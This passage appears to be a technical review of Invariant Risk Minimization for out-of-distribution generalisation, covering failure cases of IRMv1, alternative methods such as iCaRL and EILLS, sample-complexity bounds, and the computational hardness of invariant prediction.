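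Linear IRM admits exactly the same predictors as scalar IRM if the representation can be any function. A representation with a thousand outputs can put one number along a single direction and zero in every other direction, and a weighted sum of the outputs then only rescales that number. Widening the final layer therefore doesn't bring IRMv1 closer to full IRM. The gap matters in practice because, as Grunenwald and colleagues note, IRMv1 is still the version researchers typically use.

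The strength of the full test depends on the loss. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the original constraint implies only that environments agree on where the label is more likely than not to be positive, which is the right reading when the loss counts mistakes. In the earlier two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the best predictions for environments A and B have the same sign in all four rows, and that sign follows the colour. The colour would therefore pass as invariant under a loss that counts mistakes. It fails under square loss or cross-entropy because these also depend on the sizes of the predictions, which differ between A and B.

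### A colour that passes the scalar test

To separate scalar from full IRM, Kamath and colleagues changed the noise levels in the two-bit problem. The digit now agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The digit is the better guide in both. With unlimited data and square loss, the three methods give these predictions:

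| Digit bit | Colour bit | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.938 | 0.8 | 0.956 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.446 | 0.8 | 0.294 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.446 | −0.8 | −0.294 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.938 | −0.8 | −0.956 |

Changing the colour moves ERM's prediction by 0.49 and scalar IRM's by 0.66, so scalar IRM relies on the spurious feature more than ERM does. The published losses show the cost when the colour flips and agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

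| Colour agrees with label | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The 0.28 figure seems to be a mistake, since the ERM predictions above give 0.30, but the order of the three methods is the same with either value.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, found a short derivation of the scalar solution, which Kamath and colleagues include in their paper. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is the digit and $X_2$ the colour. Let $a=\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$, which is 0.8 here, and let $b=\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The scalar condition $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ becomes

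$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab=w_1a+w_2b.$$

It has to hold for both values of $b$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the invariant predictor or the zero predictor. The other is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

or $w_1=0.625$ and $w_2=\pm0.331$ in this example. A more reliable colour increases both the average squared output and the output's correlation with the label. At $w_1=1/(2a)$ the two increases are equal, so the best rescaling factor is 1 however reliable the colour is.

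These solutions exist only when $a^2>\tfrac12$, meaning the digit gives the wrong label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). The original Colored MNIST, with 25% label noise, is outside this range. Oddly, this failure appears when the invariant feature predicts the label well. Logistic loss behaves similarly, but the digit must give the wrong label less than 7.7% of the time.

More environments cannot remove the extra solutions. The gradient is a linear function of the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. Additional environments can only change which solution has the lowest training loss. The extra solution with positive $w_2$ has a loss of $0.25-0.165\,b$, and the invariant predictor always has a loss of 0.18. The two are equal when the colour is wrong 28.8% of the time. Kamath and colleagues therefore state that scalar IRM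 keeps the same predictor when any number of environments are added in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time. Because the loss is linear in $b$, only the average error rate across environments determines which of the two solutions has the lower loss.

That comparison covers only odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. Some predictors that are not odd also pass the scalar test in every environment. One of them outputs 0.9, 0.745, −0.255 and −0.9 for the four inputs in the order of the table. When the colour is wrong 28% of the time, its loss is 0.176, compared with 0.177 for the extra odd solution and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. If these predictors are included, scalar IRM stops using the colour only when the colour's average error rate reaches 32.5%. A third environment would raise the average that far only if its colour were wrong at least 52.5% of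 the time, slightly worse than chance.

Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 worse by increasing its reliance on the colour. As $\lambda$ goes from zero to infinity, IRMv1's predictor moves smoothly from ERM's to scalar IRM's.

All the predictions in the table have the sign of the digit, so all three methods still classify 90% of examples correctly after the flip. In the extra odd solutions, the digit always has a larger weight than the colour. The failure therefore affects confidence but not accuracy, which matters if someone uses the outputs as probabilities. The failure is less clear in Kamath and colleagues' tests with neural networks, which are also affected by finite data and imperfect optimisation.

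### Two invariant predictors, one of them worse

Full IRM avoids the extra solutions. It selects the truly invariant predictor with the lowest total training loss, but that predictor might not have the lowest loss in the worst environment.

Kamath and colleagues built an example with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given only $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given only $X_2$. The first input takes its three values equally often everywhere, but the second is zero with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. The second input is like a medical test whose result means the same thing in every hospital but comes back blank more often in some.

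Using both inputs would be better still, but the example rules this out, because the average label given the pair changes with $\theta$. Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 non-empty sets of input pairs by computer and confirmed that an invariant predictor can use at most one of the two inputs. The candidates are therefore $0.3X_1$, $0.3X_2$ and zero. Their losses are

$$L(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad L(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta,\qquad L(0)=0.5.$$

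If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $0.3X_2$. With $\theta=-0.1$, for example, its loss is 0.461. As $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, the second input is almost always blank and the loss approaches that of the zero predictor, 0.5. Predicting from the first input would have kept the loss at 0.47.

Almost any two environments identify the invariant predictors in this example, so the failure is not due to a lack of environments. Adding more helps only if it makes the average $\theta$ positive. If IRM instead chose the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the worst training environment, a single environment with positive $\theta$ would be enough.

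Kamath and colleagues considered a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the joint distribution of the label and the representation to be the same in every environment. Each invariant predictor then has the same loss in every environment, which leads to the right choice in this example. But no representation can satisfy the definition if the label is more common in some environments than in others, as a disease is in some hospitals. They concluded that the right definition of invariance depends on what is known about future environments. The example shows that identifying every invariance correctly does not guarantee the best worst-case loss, although the two worst-case losses here differ by at most 0.03.

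### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

The third failure requires a non-linear representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem needs more than $d_e$ environments when there are $d_e$ spurious dimensions. For the non-linear case, they kept the same Gaussian model but allowed any invertible function to mix the invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ into the input. A non-linear representation can treat different regions of the input differently, so having more environments than spurious dimensions is no longer enough to prevent failure.

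They constructed a predictor that takes advantage of this. In the simplified version, where the spurious variance is 1, the steps are:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon>1$, around the spurious mean $\mu_e$ of each training environment, and another around $-\mu_e$, where the negative examples are centred.
2. If $z_e$ falls inside any ball, output $z_c$ and replace $z_e$ with zeros.
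3. If $z_e$ falls outside all the balls, output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.
4. Apply ERM's optimal coefficients to whatever the representation outputs.

Inside the balls, this is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it is ERM's predictor.

Almost all the training data lie inside. A sample from a Gaussian in $d_e$ dimensions typically lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from the mean, with little variation, so a slightly larger ball catches nearly everything. The fraction outside is at most

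$$p=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac18\,d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

For $\epsilon=2$, this is about four in a million when $d_e=100$ and $5\times10^{-55}$ when $d_e=1{,}000$.

The IRM penalty is tiny for the same reason. The gradient for each coefficient is the average of the prediction error multiplied by the corresponding feature. Inside the balls, the spurious features are zero and the coefficients of the invariant features are already optimal. Only the points outside contribute, so the gradient is roughly proportional to $p$ and the penalty to $p^2$. The exact bound also contains a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the size of the spurious means, but for means of ordinary size the exponential decay of $p^2$ outweighs it.

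If ERM's predictor does better on the outlying points, using it there also lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to the fraction of such points. This reduction shrinks more slowly than the penalty, so for a fixed $\lambda$ and a large enough $d_e$, the objective would be lower for the constructed predictor than for the optimal invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to happen often, and they note that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples.

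Suppose the test environment is far from the training environments. With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, each ball has a radius of 14.1. Suppose also that there are five training environments, whose spurious means are perpendicular to one another and have length 10. If the test mean is minus the sum of these five means, it is 20 away from the nearest ball's centre. The squared distance of a test sample from that centre is about $20^2+100=500$, but the ball's squared radius is only 200. Nearly every test sample therefore receives ERM's prediction, whose spurious coefficients now point the wrong way.

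The general theorem covers any test environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from every centre, for some $\delta>0$. There the constructed predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction $q$ of samples, where

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

and $E$ is the number of training environments. (This bound is very loose. It exceeds 1 in the example, where the true fraction is negligible.) If the test mean is also a sufficiently strong reversal of the training means, and ERM's spurious coefficients were reasonably predictive in every training environment, the error rate is above $97.5\%-q$.

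The failure requires a test mean that reverses the correlation and is also far from all the training data. If the test environment only swaps the two classes of one training environment, as flipping the colour does, its samples land in that environment's own pair of balls and receive the invariant prediction.

### How much the construction proves

The theorem shows that a bad predictor with a near-optimal score exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. It might not, because the predictor has to switch abruptly at the surface of a set of high-dimensional balls, and switching improves the objective on almost none of the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that an optimiser can miss a bad solution, which would explain IRM's occasional successes with exactly $d_e$ environments in their linear simulations. But the objective doesn't steer training towards the good solution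 either. A network's behaviour far from its training data depends on its architecture and optimiser, which the theorem doesn't model.

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. If the test environment overlapped with the training data, its samples would fall inside the balls. The training environments also have to overlap with one another for the full constraint to restrict the predictor, because it compares average labels only for values of the representation that occur in more than one environment. If they occupied separate regions, an unrestricted model trained by ERM would satisfy the constraint exactly, since it could use each environment's best rule in that environment's region. In the two-bit problem, all four inputs occur in every environment, so a predictor cannot exploit either lack of overlap.

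More environments would fix this failure only if they nearly covered the space of possible spurious features. In 100 dimensions, covering a ball of radius 20 takes at least $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) balls of radius 14.1, and each environment supplies only two. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with such coverage, ERM should do just as well as IRM.

### Changing the assumptions or the objective

One response is to assume more about how the data arise. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed iCaRL, a method with a guarantee for non-linear representations. It first fits a generative model to recover the hidden variables behind the input, then looks for the direct causes of the label among them, using the fact that two causes become more dependent on each other once the label is known. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on those causes. With infinite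 data, the resulting classifier is optimal in every environment, provided there are no unobserved confounders and the hidden variables follow a flexible exponential-family distribution given the label and environment.

The guarantee also requires the parameters of that distribution to vary enough across combinations of label and environment. If $k$ statistics describe the distribution, the method needs $k+1$ suitably different combinations. Each hidden variable has at least two statistics, so with a binary label and $n$ hidden variables the method needs at least $n+1$ environments. A label with many values requires fewer environments, sometimes just one. The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues doesn't meet the variation condition because the variance of its invariant features never changes. The two theorems are therefore compatible, but iCaRL's gives IRM no guarantee in the setting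 where the bad predictor exists.

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on a non-linear regression problem with two training environments and 1,000 samples from each. Its mean squared error in a distant test environment was 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. All three methods did much worse than always predicting zero, which would have given an error of about 1 because the target had a variance of 1.

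Another reply is to solve something closer to the original two-level problem. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) replaces the gradient penalty with a meta-learning procedure. The method adjusts the model to one environment with a gradient step, measures the adjusted model's loss in the other environments, and updates the original model to reduce that loss. An extra term penalises differences between these losses. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 70.4% test accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1. When the images contained a second spurious feature, a small patch in one corner, the accuracies were 54.5% and 13.4% respectively.

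Bae and colleagues attribute the improvement to dropping the linear classifier, but these experiments cannot establish that. Their labels had 25% noise, a level at which scalar and full IRM select the same predictor in the two-bit problem, so the gain there more likely comes from optimisation or from better use of limited data. With two spurious features, the method's 54.5% accuracy is barely above chance, although the digit alone allows 75%, so the method avoided relying on the spurious features but learned little about the digits. They offer no theorem, and their single gradient step only approximates the best classifier for an environment.

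More recent work has mostly modified the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that low training loss alone makes the IRMv1 penalty small. If the total training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. A predictor that uses a spurious feature to predict the label almost perfectly in every training environment therefore has a small penalty, however much data there is. Their remedy squares the gradient for each example before averaging and gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty, as if a more extreme environment existed. They report better results than earlier IRM variants. But with noisy labels the new penalty isn't zero at an invariant predictor. In the two-bit problem with 10% digit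 noise, it is 0.23 in every environment for the full IRM solution and 0 for the zero predictor, so a large penalty weight would favour the zero predictor.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead let the penalty weight depend on the representation and trained it adversarially to make the penalty as large as possible. They did so because a version of IRM with a fixed weight cannot in general reach the lowest worst-case risk without further conditions. An adaptive weight may help training to balance the two terms, but it cannot remove the difference between scalar and full IRM. At the extra two-bit solutions, the gradient is zero in every environment, so the penalty stays zero however large the weight is.

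The shape of a penalty also affects what happens as its weight grows. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, used the theory of phase transitions from physics to show that some penalties eliminate a spurious feature entirely at a finite weight, whereas others only shrink its influence. In their model, a penalty can remove the spurious feature and keep the stable one only if the spurious feature disappears at a lower weight than the stable one. Which one disappears first depends on how well each feature predicts the label relative to how much it varies across environments. Their cleanest results assume that this variation is known, but they note that observations from finitely many environments cannot determine it uniquely without further causal or structural assumptions.

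## How much data each method needs, by type of shift

The theorems so far assume that the risk and gradient in each environment are known exactly, but in practice a learner has to estimate them from a sample. Ahuja and colleagues were the first to work out how large a sample IRM needs. They compared IRM with ERM on sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy with a given probability. Under covariate shift, the two methods need almost the same amount of data. With confounders or anti-causal features, ERM learns the wrong predictor however much data it has, but IRM can learn the right one if the environments are varied enough.

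### The target and the relaxed constraint

The analysis assumes that some representation $\Phi^*$ of the input, such as the shape of the animal, is invariant, meaning that the average label given $\Phi^*(X)$ is the same function $m$ in every environment, seen or unseen. The variance of the label around that average must also be a constant, $\xi^2$. Finally, in at least one possible environment, the rest of the input, such as the background, must carry no information about the label once $\Phi^*(X)$ is known.

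Proposition 1 states that, for square loss, the optimal invariant predictor $m\circ\Phi^*$ then has the lowest possible OOD risk. Its risk is $\xi^2$ in every environment. In the environment where the background adds nothing, no predictor can get below $\xi^2$, so none can have a better worst case. (The earlier example in which IRM picks the worse of two invariant predictors violates the constant-variance assumption.)

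A finite sample cannot show that a gradient is exactly zero, so Ahuja and colleagues relax the IRM constraint. Let $\pi^e$ be the share of the training data that comes from environment $e$, and define the total penalty as

$$R'(\Phi)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\pi^e\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

The relaxed problem is to find the predictor with the lowest training risk among those with $R'(\Phi)\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the slack. Empirical IRM solves the same problem using estimates of the risk and the penalty. A smaller slack has the same effect as a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1. The classifier $w$ is a single number here, so the results concern the scalar version of IRM.

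### Estimating a squared average

The standard proof for ERM relies on the training loss being an average of independent terms, one per example. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such an average is far from its expected value. Summing this bound over all $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors in the model class shows that, with enough data, every predictor's training loss is close to its true risk with high probability. The predictor with the lowest training loss then has nearly the lowest true risk.

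Proposition 3 is this textbook result. If no loss exceeds $L$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ ERM's risk is within $\nu$ of the best in the class, provided that the number of examples $N$ satisfies

$$N>\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The proof does not apply directly to IRM because the penalty is a sum of squared expectations. Squaring a sample's average gradient overestimates the squared expectation, on average, by the variance of the gradient divided by the number of examples. The estimate is also not an average of independent terms, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

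Ahuja and colleagues solve this by pairing examples. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients for two independent examples from the same environment, the expected value of $gg'$ is the square of the expected gradient. The average of these products over all pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Each example belongs to only one pair, so $N$ examples yield $N/2$ products.

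The constraint creates a further difficulty. A small error in the estimated penalty can admit a predictor that the true constraint excludes, or exclude one that it admits. To rule this out, Ahuja and colleagues define a margin,

$$\kappa=\min_{\Phi\in\mathcal{H}}|R'(\Phi)-\epsilon|,$$

which measures how close any predictor's penalty comes to the cut-off. If every estimate is accurate to within $\kappa/2$, exactly the right predictors pass. Proposition 2 gives the sample size for this. If $L'$ is the largest possible size of the gradient for one example, then

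$$N>\max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough for empirical IRM to find a predictor that satisfies the true constraint and has a risk within $\nu$ of the best that does. The result holds for square loss and cross-entropy, and it assumes nothing about the type of shift.

This generality makes the bound weak. If the penalties of a million predictors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the one nearest the cut-off would typically be within a millionth of it, and the bound would be around $10^{15}$ examples. In an infinite class the margin is usually zero, because the penalty varies continuously from one predictor to the next. For such classes, Ahuja and colleagues accept a solution that nearly satisfies the constraint. Propositions 2 and 3 also do not establish which method is better, because the two may converge to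 different predictors.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM both converge to $m$, the average label given the whole input, if the environments cover the same inputs and the model class contains $m$. Since $m$ minimises the risk in every environment, its IRM penalty is zero.

Proposition 4 states that ERM's risk is within $\nu$ of the risk of $m$ under the same condition as before. For IRM, the condition is

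$$N>\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right\}.$$

(The published statement has $2/\delta$ in the last logarithm, but the proof gives $4/\delta$.)

The margin $\kappa$ no longer appears because IRM does not have to classify every predictor correctly here. It only has to avoid excluding $m$, so the second term does not depend on the size of the class. Wrongly admitting another predictor does no harm, because IRM selects it only if its training loss is at least as low as that of $m$, in which case its true risk is also close to that of $m$.

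Suppose $L=L'=1$, the class contains a million predictors, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$. ERM's bound is $800\log(4\times10^7)$, or about 14,000 examples. For IRM, the first term is $800\log(8\times10^7)$, or about 14,600, and the second is about 7,000, so 14,600 examples are enough. IRM's bound is about 550 higher because its proof splits the failure probability $\delta$ between two events.

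The bounds can be further apart. With square loss, labels of $\pm1$ and predictions between $-1$ and 1, both $L$ and $L'$ are 4. ERM's bound then rises to about 224,000 and IRM's to 1.8 million, because IRM's second term grows with the fourth power of $L'$. Its first term is larger only when the class has more than about $10^{59}$ predictors. But seven 32-bit parameters are enough to exceed that number, so the two bounds are nearly equal for neural networks.

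All these numbers are upper bounds on the data each method needs, so comparing them cannot prove that one method needs more than the other. Far fewer examples may be enough. For example, the ERM bound allows for losses anywhere between $-L$ and $L$, but square loss is never negative, and using that fact alone reduces the bound from 14,000 examples to 3,500.

In their conference slides, Ahuja and colleagues present the same bounds under the name "selection bias", for a label that is a fixed function of the invariant features. In their Colored MNIST experiment with this kind of selection, too, no method was clearly better.

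### Confounders and anti-causal features

For the other types of shift, Ahuja and colleagues use the linear regression model from Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem. In this model, $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the label and $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients of the optimal invariant predictor.

ERM converges to $\beta$ only if the correlations between the inputs and the noise cancel across environments:

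$$\sum_{e}\pi^e\,\mathbb{E}^e[X\varepsilon]=0.$$

Ahuja and colleagues prove that if at least one of these correlations is non-zero, almost every way of dividing the data among environments violates this condition. A confounder makes the correlation non-zero by influencing both the noise and a spurious feature. An anti-causal feature does so because it depends on the label, which includes the noise.

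*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A cause $X_1$ with variance 0.5 produces $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ also has variance 0.5. $Y$ produces $X_2=sY$ plus noise of variance 1, and only $s$ differs between environments. If $s$ is 0.25 in one environment and 0.75 in the other, ERM on equal amounts of data from each converges to the coefficients $(0.89,\,0.21)$. The target is $(1,0)$, so even with unlimited data ERM is off by a distance of 0.24. The bias would vanish if $s$ were $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

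Proposition 5 gives the guarantee for IRM. With the slack set to $\epsilon/2$, square loss and

$$N>\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, every solution $\hat\Phi$ of empirical IRM satisfies $\|\hat\Phi-\beta\|\le\sqrt\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the environments meet a diversity condition. The accuracy $\nu$ of the training loss does not appear in this bound. Under the diversity condition, every predictor in the class that satisfies the constraint is already close to $\beta$, so it does not matter which one has the lowest loss.

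With the same values as before, the sufficient sample sizes are:

| Type of shift | Method | What the bound guarantees | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | Risk within 0.1 of the target's | 14,000 |
| Covariate shift | IRM | Risk within 0.1 of the target's | 14,600 |
| Confounded or anti-causal | ERM | Risk within 0.1 of a biased predictor's | 14,000 |
| Confounded or anti-causal | IRM | Coefficients within 0.32 of the target | 28,000 |
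| Confounded or anti-causal | IRM | Coefficients within 0.1 of the target | 2.8 million |

The last row is so large because a distance of 0.1 requires $\epsilon=0.01$, and the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore multiplies the bound by 16. Ahuja and colleagues note that their ERM bound under covariate shift has the same form, where order $1/\nu^2$ examples give a distance of order $\sqrt\nu$. But both bounds are loose. In ordinary linear regression, halving the distance takes only about four times as much data.

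The paired estimator accounts for part of the data requirement. The true penalty is zero at the target. With 1,000 examples from an environment and gradients of variance 1, squaring the average gradient would give about 0.001, whereas the average of 500 paired products typically misses zero by about 0.045. Pairing simplifies the proof but makes the estimate much noisier near the target, the region that matters most.

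### The diversity condition

For square loss and a linear predictor $\Phi$, the gradient in environment $e$ is $2\,\Phi\cdot q_e$, where $q_e$ is the vector from the proof of Arjovsky and colleagues' bound on the number of environments, with $v=\Phi$. A wrong predictor satisfies the constraint exactly when it is perpendicular to every $q_e$. To prevent this, the vectors $q_e$ must point in all $n$ directions of the input space. The smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_e q_eq_e^\top$, written $\mu$ here, measures how well they do so. If $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the data from any environment, then

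$$R'(\Phi)\ \ge\ 4\,\pi_{\min}\,\mu\,\|\Phi\|^2.$$

The zero predictor passes any invariance test, so the model class must also exclude predictors with $\|\Phi\|^2\le\omega$ for some positive $\omega$. If $\mu$ is large enough for every $\Phi$ at least $\sqrt\epsilon$ from the target $\beta$, all those predictors violate the constraint, and only predictors within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of $\beta$ remain.

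The proof requires $\mu\ge 1/(4\pi_{\min}\omega)$, though the paper's main text omits the $\omega$. This is stricter than necessary because it forces the penalty above 1 for every predictor farther than $\sqrt\epsilon$ from the target, while the proof only needs the penalty to exceed $\epsilon$. No fixed set of environments can satisfy the condition as $\epsilon$ shrinks, because the penalty is zero at the target and grows smoothly around it. When $L'=1$, as in the table, the penalty of a predictor in the class can never exceed 1. Requiring only $\mu\ge\epsilon/(4\pi_{\min}\omega)$ avoids both problems, and the rest of the proof still holds.

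Either version implies linear general position for representations of rank 1, which requires at least $2n$ environments for $n$ inputs, or 20 for ten. Having that many environments does not guarantee that the condition holds. In the two-bit problem with 10% digit noise, the extra scalar solution lies 0.37 from the target and has zero penalty at every level of colour reliability. So if only colour reliability differs between environments, the condition fails for any $\epsilon$ below 0.14, no matter how many environments there are.

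Proposition 6 extends the guarantee to labels that depend on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree $p$. Ahuja and colleagues treat every product of up to $p$ inputs as a new input and then apply the linear result. The number of environments must grow as $n^p$. Ten inputs have 65 distinct products of degree at most 2 (including the inputs themselves) and 285 of degree at most 3, so a quadratic needs at least 130 environments and a cubic at least 570. The published construction lists some products twice, such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero, so the condition can hold only after the duplicates are removed. The input must still be a linear mixture of the hidden features, and Ahuja and colleagues leave non-linear mixtures to future work.

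### Other costs of the guarantee

The sample size in the bounds is the total across all environments, so 28,000 examples could mean 1,400 from each of 20 environments or about 49 from each of 570. The number of environments does not appear in the formula, but it affects the diversity condition. With more environments, $\pi_{\min}$ is smaller, so $\mu$ has to be larger.

The bound also grows with $L'^4$, so doubling the largest possible gradient multiplies the 28,000 by 16, to about 450,000. For linear predictors with a fixed limit on $\|\Phi\|$, this maximum tends to grow with the number of inputs, so the bound depends on the dimension even though $n$ does not appear in it.

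Proposition 5 assumes that the model class is finite and contains the target exactly. A million linear predictors in ten dimensions amount to about four possible values for each coefficient, and a real target is unlikely to fall on so coarse a grid. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also prove a version for all linear predictors whose norm lies between two limits. It requires

$$N>\frac{32L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\left[n\log\frac{16\,C'\sqrt{\Omega n}}{\epsilon}+\log\frac2\delta\right],$$

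where $\Omega$ is the largest allowed value of $\|\Phi\|^2$ and $C'$ limits how quickly the penalty changes with $\Phi$. If both are 1, ten inputs and $\epsilon=0.1$ give about 211,000 examples instead of 28,000.

Ahuja and colleagues extended Propositions 2 and 4 to cross-entropy but could not extend Proposition 5. Proposition 5's guarantee therefore does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy, even though IRM did better than ERM in their confounded and anti-causal versions of Colored MNIST.

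Proposition 5 also has a published erratum. Parulekar and Shakkottai, who helped prove the guarantee for most new environments discussed earlier, found an error in the original proof. Ahuja and colleagues thanked them in the corrected 2022 version, which contains a new proof, and stated that the main findings had not changed. The erratum does not describe the error. The abstract of the conference version claimed that IRM gets close to the target and put no restriction on the type of model, whereas the corrected abstract limits the claim to "polynomial generative models".

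### Faster rates for separate variables

Fan and colleagues proved a stronger finite-sample guarantee for a different method. Their method can work with only two environments, and halving the error takes about four times as much data instead of sixteen. The main restriction is that the invariant relationship must involve a subset of the inputs themselves, not hidden features mixed into all of them. The method therefore suits a table of named measurements, such as age and blood pressure, better than the pixels of an image.

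Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimises

$$\sum_e\mathbb{E}^e\big[(Y-b\cdot X)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j:\,b_j\neq0}\ \sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}^e\big[(Y-b\cdot X)\,X_j\big]\Big)^2$$

over the coefficients $b$. The penalty is zero only if the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected input in every environment. IRMv1 checks just one number per environment, the correlation between the error and the prediction as a whole, so EILLS obtains more information from each environment.

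EILLS can identify the target if, for every subset of inputs that contains a spurious one, the least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments. (An input is spurious here if it correlates with the noise in the pooled data.) There are only finitely many subsets, so two environments are usually enough, for much the same reason as in the two-bit problem. One exception is the example with $X_2=sY$ plus noise, where the best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 for both $s=\tfrac12$ and $s=2$. No method can determine from those two environments whether $X_1$ or $X_2$ is the invariant input.

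The weight $\gamma$ must exceed a threshold of roughly the squared average bias of least squares divided by the variance of that bias across environments. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with cows on grass and camels on sand. The threshold is moderate if the association holds for 90% of animals in one environment and 60% in the other. It is also moderate for 51% and 53%, because such a weak association causes little bias. For 90% and 89%, the bias is large and hardly varies, so the threshold is much higher and the method needs more data.

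With $N$ examples divided equally among $E$ environments, the distance from the target is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}+\frac{nE}{N}.$$

This assumes that the inputs are not nearly collinear, that no true coefficient is very small and that a moderate $\gamma$ is enough. The first term is the best possible rate for ordinary linear regression. For ten inputs, two environments and 1,000 examples, the expression equals 0.12. An unknown constant multiplies this value, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.8 million in the table, but the rate is clearly better. Fan and colleagues obtained this rate with a localisation argument, which relies on the estimated penalty being more accurate near the target.

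The full bound also grows in proportion to $\gamma$. In the example with $X_2$, the threshold is of order 4 when $s$ is 0.25 and 0.75, but of order 100 when $s$ is 0.45 and 0.55. The second pair makes the error bound 25 times larger, and offsetting that in the leading term would take 625 times as much data. ERM has about the same bias in both cases.

If a spurious input's correlation with the noise is $\eta$, the theory guarantees that EILLS removes it once each environment has well over $n\left(\frac{1}{\eta^2E}+\frac1\eta\right)$ examples. Detecting a weaker spurious input therefore takes more data, but the coefficients can be accurate with far fewer examples because a weakly correlated input adds little error even when EILLS keeps it.

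### When there is enough data but too much computation

All these guarantees apply to the exact solution of an optimisation problem, and finding that solution may be infeasible. For EILLS, the only method guaranteed to find it is a search through every subset of the inputs, and 70 inputs have about $10^{21}$ subsets. Fan and colleagues report that a continuous approximation works in simulations with 70 inputs, but nobody has proved that it finds the solution in general.

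The difficulty extends beyond EILLS, as Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They gave the learner the exact covariances for two environments, which amounts to unlimited data for a linear method. The learner must decide whether any subset of the inputs has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both environments. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

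The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a search for an invariant predictor. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. A clause with three variables can be satisfied by seven assignments of those variables. Gu and colleagues create one input for each of the seven, plus one extra input for the whole problem, so 100 clauses become 701 inputs. In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated, and the best coefficient for every input in a subset is 1. They choose the covariances of the second environment so that coefficients of 1 are optimal there only if the subset contains the extra input and exactly one input per clause, and the assignments those inputs represent don't contradict each other. An invariant subset therefore exists exactly when the 3SAT problem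 has a solution.

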